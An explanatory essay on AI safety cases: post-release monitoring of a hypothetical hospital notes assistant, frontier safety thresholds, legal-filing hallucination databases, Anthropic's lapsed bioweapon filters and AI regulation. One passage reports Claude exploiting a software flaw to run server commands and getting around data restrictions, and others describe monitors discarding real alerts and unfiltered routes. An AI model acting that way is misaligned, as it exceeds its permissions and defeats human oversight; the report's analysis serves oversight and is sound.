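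In Anthropic's favor, it published 186 pages that include embarrassing details, listed ways its argument could fail, and did not claim that its models were free of misalignment. Mowshowitz disputes many of its claims but still thinks a rating of "low" is about right. Such safety cases are also hard to produce. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the pilot report took six months and information from hundreds of people, and that work on real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

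The field also lacks agreed methods that would let a developer do much better. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled way exists to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. For example, Anthropic claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" but has not specified how many intrusions, or how serious, would make the expected harm higher than low, so no incident short of a catastrophe would clearly refute the claim.

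Giving reviewers more access helps them assess a safety argument, but other readers may be unable to check their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed what important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement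 of the missing evidence.

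## Checking the safety case after release

A safety case describes a system and its users at the time of approval. The hypothetical hospital group could approve the note-writing assistant in January on good evidence. By June, the supplier might have changed the model, a new clinic might have brought in many patients who need interpreters, and the doctors might be reading the drafts less carefully. The hospital group should keep measuring the things its argument depends on so that it can detect such changes before a patient is injured.

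### What to monitor and when to reopen the case

For the invented-allergy branch, the monitoring plan could look like this, with made-up thresholds.

| Link | What to measure | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of consultations with an interpreter, from appointment records | The share rises 5 percentage points above the one assumed |
| Failure | Invented allergies in a random sample of drafts, compared with recordings | Reviewers find 5 or more in a month's sample of 3,000 |
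| Catching | Share of those allergies still present in the signed notes | Doctors miss more than 70% over a year |
| Consequence | Injuries that staff or patients trace to a note | Anyone reports one |

A new model version, new instructions or new tools should also reopen the case. The hospital should decide beforehand what reopening involves, such as switching the assistant off in the affected clinics until somebody has redone the calculation.

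Changes in the usage mix give the earliest warning. In the earlier example, the assistant invented 0.5 allergies per 1,000 notes when the patient came alone and 6 when an interpreter was present. If 10% of consultations shifted from patients coming alone to patients with an interpreter, the expected rate of invented allergies would rise by 0.55 per 1,000 notes. The hospital could see that shift in its appointment records within a week, long before reviewers had counted enough errors to detect the increase.

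A threshold for the failure rate has to allow for chance. If errors occur independently, a threshold of five in 3,000 notes works like this:

| True rate per 1,000 notes | Expected errors in the sample | Chance of reopening the case that month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (half the limit) | 1.5 | 2% |
| 1 (at the limit) | 3 | 18% |
| 2 (twice the limit) | 6 | 71% |

This would cause a false alarm about once every four and a half years if the rate stayed at half the limit, and would usually detect a rate of twice the limit within two months. But 3,000 notes a month is over a third of all the notes the group's doctors write. A smaller sample would cost less but take longer to detect a high rate.

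The correction rate alone can mislead, since doctors may edit less because the drafts have improved or because they have stopped checking. Suppose 100 of the year's 100,000 drafts contain an invented allergy, and 60 of these errors remain in the signed notes. A year later, 90 of 100,000 drafts contain one, and 80 remain. The model has improved, but doctors now miss 89% of its invented allergies instead of 60%, and a third more false entries reach patients' records. The hospital would see this only by checking both the drafts and the signed notes.

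Reported harm is the measurement closest to the top-level claim, but it is usually the weakest evidence. Suppose staff trace only one injury in ten to the note that led to it. If the assistant caused 20 injuries a year, twice the limit, there would be a 14% chance of a year with no reports, compared with 37% at exactly the limit. A year without reports is therefore only 2.7 times as likely at the limit as at double the limit.

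### Linking claims to live data

Lee and colleagues propose to connect these measurements to the safety case, building on earlier work on "dynamic" safety cases. In their scheme, a software builder links each claim to its evidence and updates the case as test and monitoring results arrive. A government body or accredited third party uses a validator to check that the case is complete and that the controls still work. A registry stores the approved versions so an auditor can trace what changed.

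If the supplier updated the note-writing assistant in March, the evidence for its failure rate would be marked as out of date. The claim about the failure rate, and the claim about injuries that rests on it, would then be unsupported until reviewers had sampled notes from the new version.

This would improve on a document that nobody opens after approval. But a safety case could then easily look current without anyone having thought about it again, especially if software regenerates the claims as well as the evidence. A sensible compromise would be to let software withdraw a claim automatically but require a person to restore it. Live data also can't reveal a problem with an assumption that nobody chose to measure.

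For catastrophic risks, developers can't wait to count harms, so they have to set thresholds on earlier links in the chain from model failure to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of virology skills. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet a matching threshold, and if it can't, the developer should pause. The developer has to use a risk model to show why meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk tolerable.

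Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the best was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could manage risk better or worse than its framework suggests. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold defined by a word like "severe".

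A threshold is also of little use if the developer moves it when a model gets close. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons once applied to an AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now requires that the AI be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better. Mowshowitz accepts that developers sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but argues that they should need a much stronger reason when a model is about to trigger it.

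The safety case should also include the error rates of monitoring. Anthropic's automated monitors of internal use produce far more alerts than people can read, so a second stage filters them and staff review about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's evaluations it also discarded most of the real problems. If staff find few problems in a week, the models may have behaved well, or the second stage may have discarded the evidence.

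### Court filings with invented citations

Incident databases record failures that people have already noticed. One of the most thorough is Damien Charlotin's collection of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings, typically invented citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in May.

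Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An allegation isn't enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

Such records are good evidence that a harm pathway exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. After this case, the maker of a legal research tool would struggle to argue in a safety case that lawyers always check their sources.

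But the database gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. If the 2,334 cases came from a million such filings, about one filing in 430 led to an entry, and if they came from 100 million, about one in 43,000 did.

The trend is just as hard to interpret, because the number of cases also depends on how much lawyers use AI. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, which is plausible. If the use of AI in filings doubled between the first and third quarters, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing fell by 59%, but if lawyers became nervous and halved their use, it rose by 63%.

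Cases added late to the database may explain part of the decline. It grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the quarterly figures count cases by decision date, and the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 700 of the 879 were decided in that period and the rest were older decisions that Charlotin found later. The fourth quarter's count of 117 so far would then be especially incomplete. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision in October may concern a document from the spring.

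Charlotin concludes that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) nevertheless calls them a significant issue and says he was wrong to expect that better technology would have solved it by now. Without a count of uses, we can't tell from the records which of them is right.

Tests measure how often a tool fails, but not how often its failures cause harm. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. If 10,000 lawyers each asked such a tool one question a week, and it failed at the tested rate, they would receive at least 88,000 faulty answers a year. Charlotin has recorded about 1,400 court cases for 2026 so far, covering every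 kind of AI tool. Lawyers may have caught nearly all the errors before filing, many errors may not have mattered, or courts may have missed many of them.

The cases missing from Charlotin's database could include the worst ones, because it records an invented precedent only after somebody discovers it. If a judge relies on one to decide a case and nobody notices, the harm is greater but the database has no record of it. The database also covers the United States best, because court documents are easier to obtain there.

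Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In Lee's UK collection, people without a lawyer account for 64% of entries and lawyers or their firms for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't establish who makes more errors. Judges may check citations from people without a lawyer more carefully, and nobody has counted how many filings in each group used AI.

### Attribution and near misses

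The model's role can be uncertain even when an incident is well documented. Lee's 100 entries mix confirmed, suspected and disputed uses of AI. In one recent English case, a senior prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist, and two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The link to AI comes from the Guardian, which understood that the reference originated in an AI response to an internet search (quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, guestposter, 2026).

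Proving that AI wrote the false text doesn't prove that the text changed the outcome. Charlotin's database includes an Australian appeal in which a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with help from a chatbot. The court dismissed the appeal, but he would probably have lost anyway, because the court found no merit in his other grounds.

Medicine has a harder version of this problem. Suppose 12 in 100 pneumonia patients end up in intensive care after a second-choice antibiotic, compared with 10 in 100 after penicillin. If 100 patients are wrongly recorded as allergic to penicillin and get the second-choice antibiotic, 12 would go to intensive care, two of them because of the error, but a doctor reading the 12 records could not tell which two. To detect the harm, a hospital would have to compare groups of patients, because each incident form covers only one patient.

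Near misses, failures that could have led to harm but didn't, are more common than injuries. In the earlier event tree, six prescribers a year discovered a false allergy by asking the patient, while 1.2 patients a year were injured. If each prescriber reported the discovery, the hospital would have about five near misses to learn from for every injury.

The number of reported near misses is a poor measure of safety, though. Suppose only a quarter of prescribers asked about the allergy instead of half. The reports would fall from six to three a year while the injuries rose from 1.2 to 1.8. Reported near misses can fall because a barrier has weakened, or rise because staff have become better at reporting.

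AI developers have also begun to publish near misses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and withholds details that could expose the organisations' weaknesses. The report is useful for hazard analysis because it shows which barriers a model can get past. An analyst would also need to know how many tasks Claude attempted and how much of the small impact was due to luck.

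### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A safety case can cite tests of how often people get past such a filter, but those results apply only when the filter is switched on.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that this assumption had been false for one group of users. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms that contractors use to rate and talk to Claude. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

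A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. This gave the two a common cause of failure, though a safety case might have counted them as separate barriers, with the log catching whatever the filter let through. The gap also produced no alerts, so anyone relying on alerts could not have distinguished it from perfect behaviour.

A simple formula shows how much such a gap can matter. If a share $c$ of dangerous attempts passes through the filter and the filter misses a share $u$ of those, the share that gets through overall is

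$$U = c\,u + (1 - c)$$

As a made-up example, suppose the filter misses 1% of the attempts it sees and 5% of attempts use a route with no filter. About 6% of attempts then get through, six times the tested rate, and even with a perfect filter, 5% would get through. The figure for $c$ has to describe attempts, not ordinary traffic, because an attacker who learns about the unfiltered route will choose it.

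After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, another 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 remained. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

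This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but finding no misuse in 30 of 378 transcripts is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. The search's reliability also depends on how many dangerous messages Sonnet 5 overlooked. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Anthropic still raised its risk estimate. Its February Risk Report had rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms, and in August it retrospectively changed that rating to "low". It also raised its rating for misalignment, for different reasons. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and notes how long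 the mistake lasted and how many people it affected.

Raising the estimate from "very low" to "low" makes sense even if no contractor did anything wrong. The February estimate assumed that the filters covered all the traffic that mattered. Finding one large exception makes others more likely, so it reduces confidence in every claim that relied on the same kind of checking. But neither label has a published number, so readers can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

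A simple count of blocked exchanges could have revealed the gap within days. Filters sometimes block harmless messages by mistake. Suppose this one normally blocked one exchange in 100,000. The contractor platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a working filter would have blocked about four a day, and the chance of it blocking none for three days in a row would have been about six in a million. An engineer could also write a harmless test message that the filter should always block and send it through every route once an hour. Both checks test whether the filter is running, not how well it works.

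Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was available without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but a fast response limits harm only after somebody has noticed the failure.

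### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU comes closest to requiring the reasoning that a safety case contains. Its AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice. Signatories give the AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk.

For each systemic risk, the code requires signatories to use scenarios to model how the risk could lead to harm and then, as a separate duty, to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a description in words. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, and update their report to the AI Office if something seriously undermines their reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Discovering a gap like the one in Anthropic's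 filters could undermine those reasons enough to require an update. The code leaves signatories to propose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no acceptable probability for such an incident and does not cover harm that builds up through many small ones, such as errors in clinical notes.

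*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a group report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the purpose of California's law is to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also says that California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

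A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer can plainly break a promise to reopen its safety case after five failures in 3,000 tests, but it probably can't break a promise to take "appropriate" action.

The UK has no legislation for frontier AI safety. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls on the UK to define the harms it wants to prevent and the risks it will accept. The committee says the UK also lacks mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of safety claims, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which the committee says does not guarantee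 "disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company safety assessments differ".

These recommendations come from a parliamentary committee and are not binding. They would work poorly if the government adopted only some of them. For example, a regulator could learn from mandatory reports that a filter had been off for eleven months, but without a defined limit on risk, it would have no agreed basis for deciding whether the model should stay in service.
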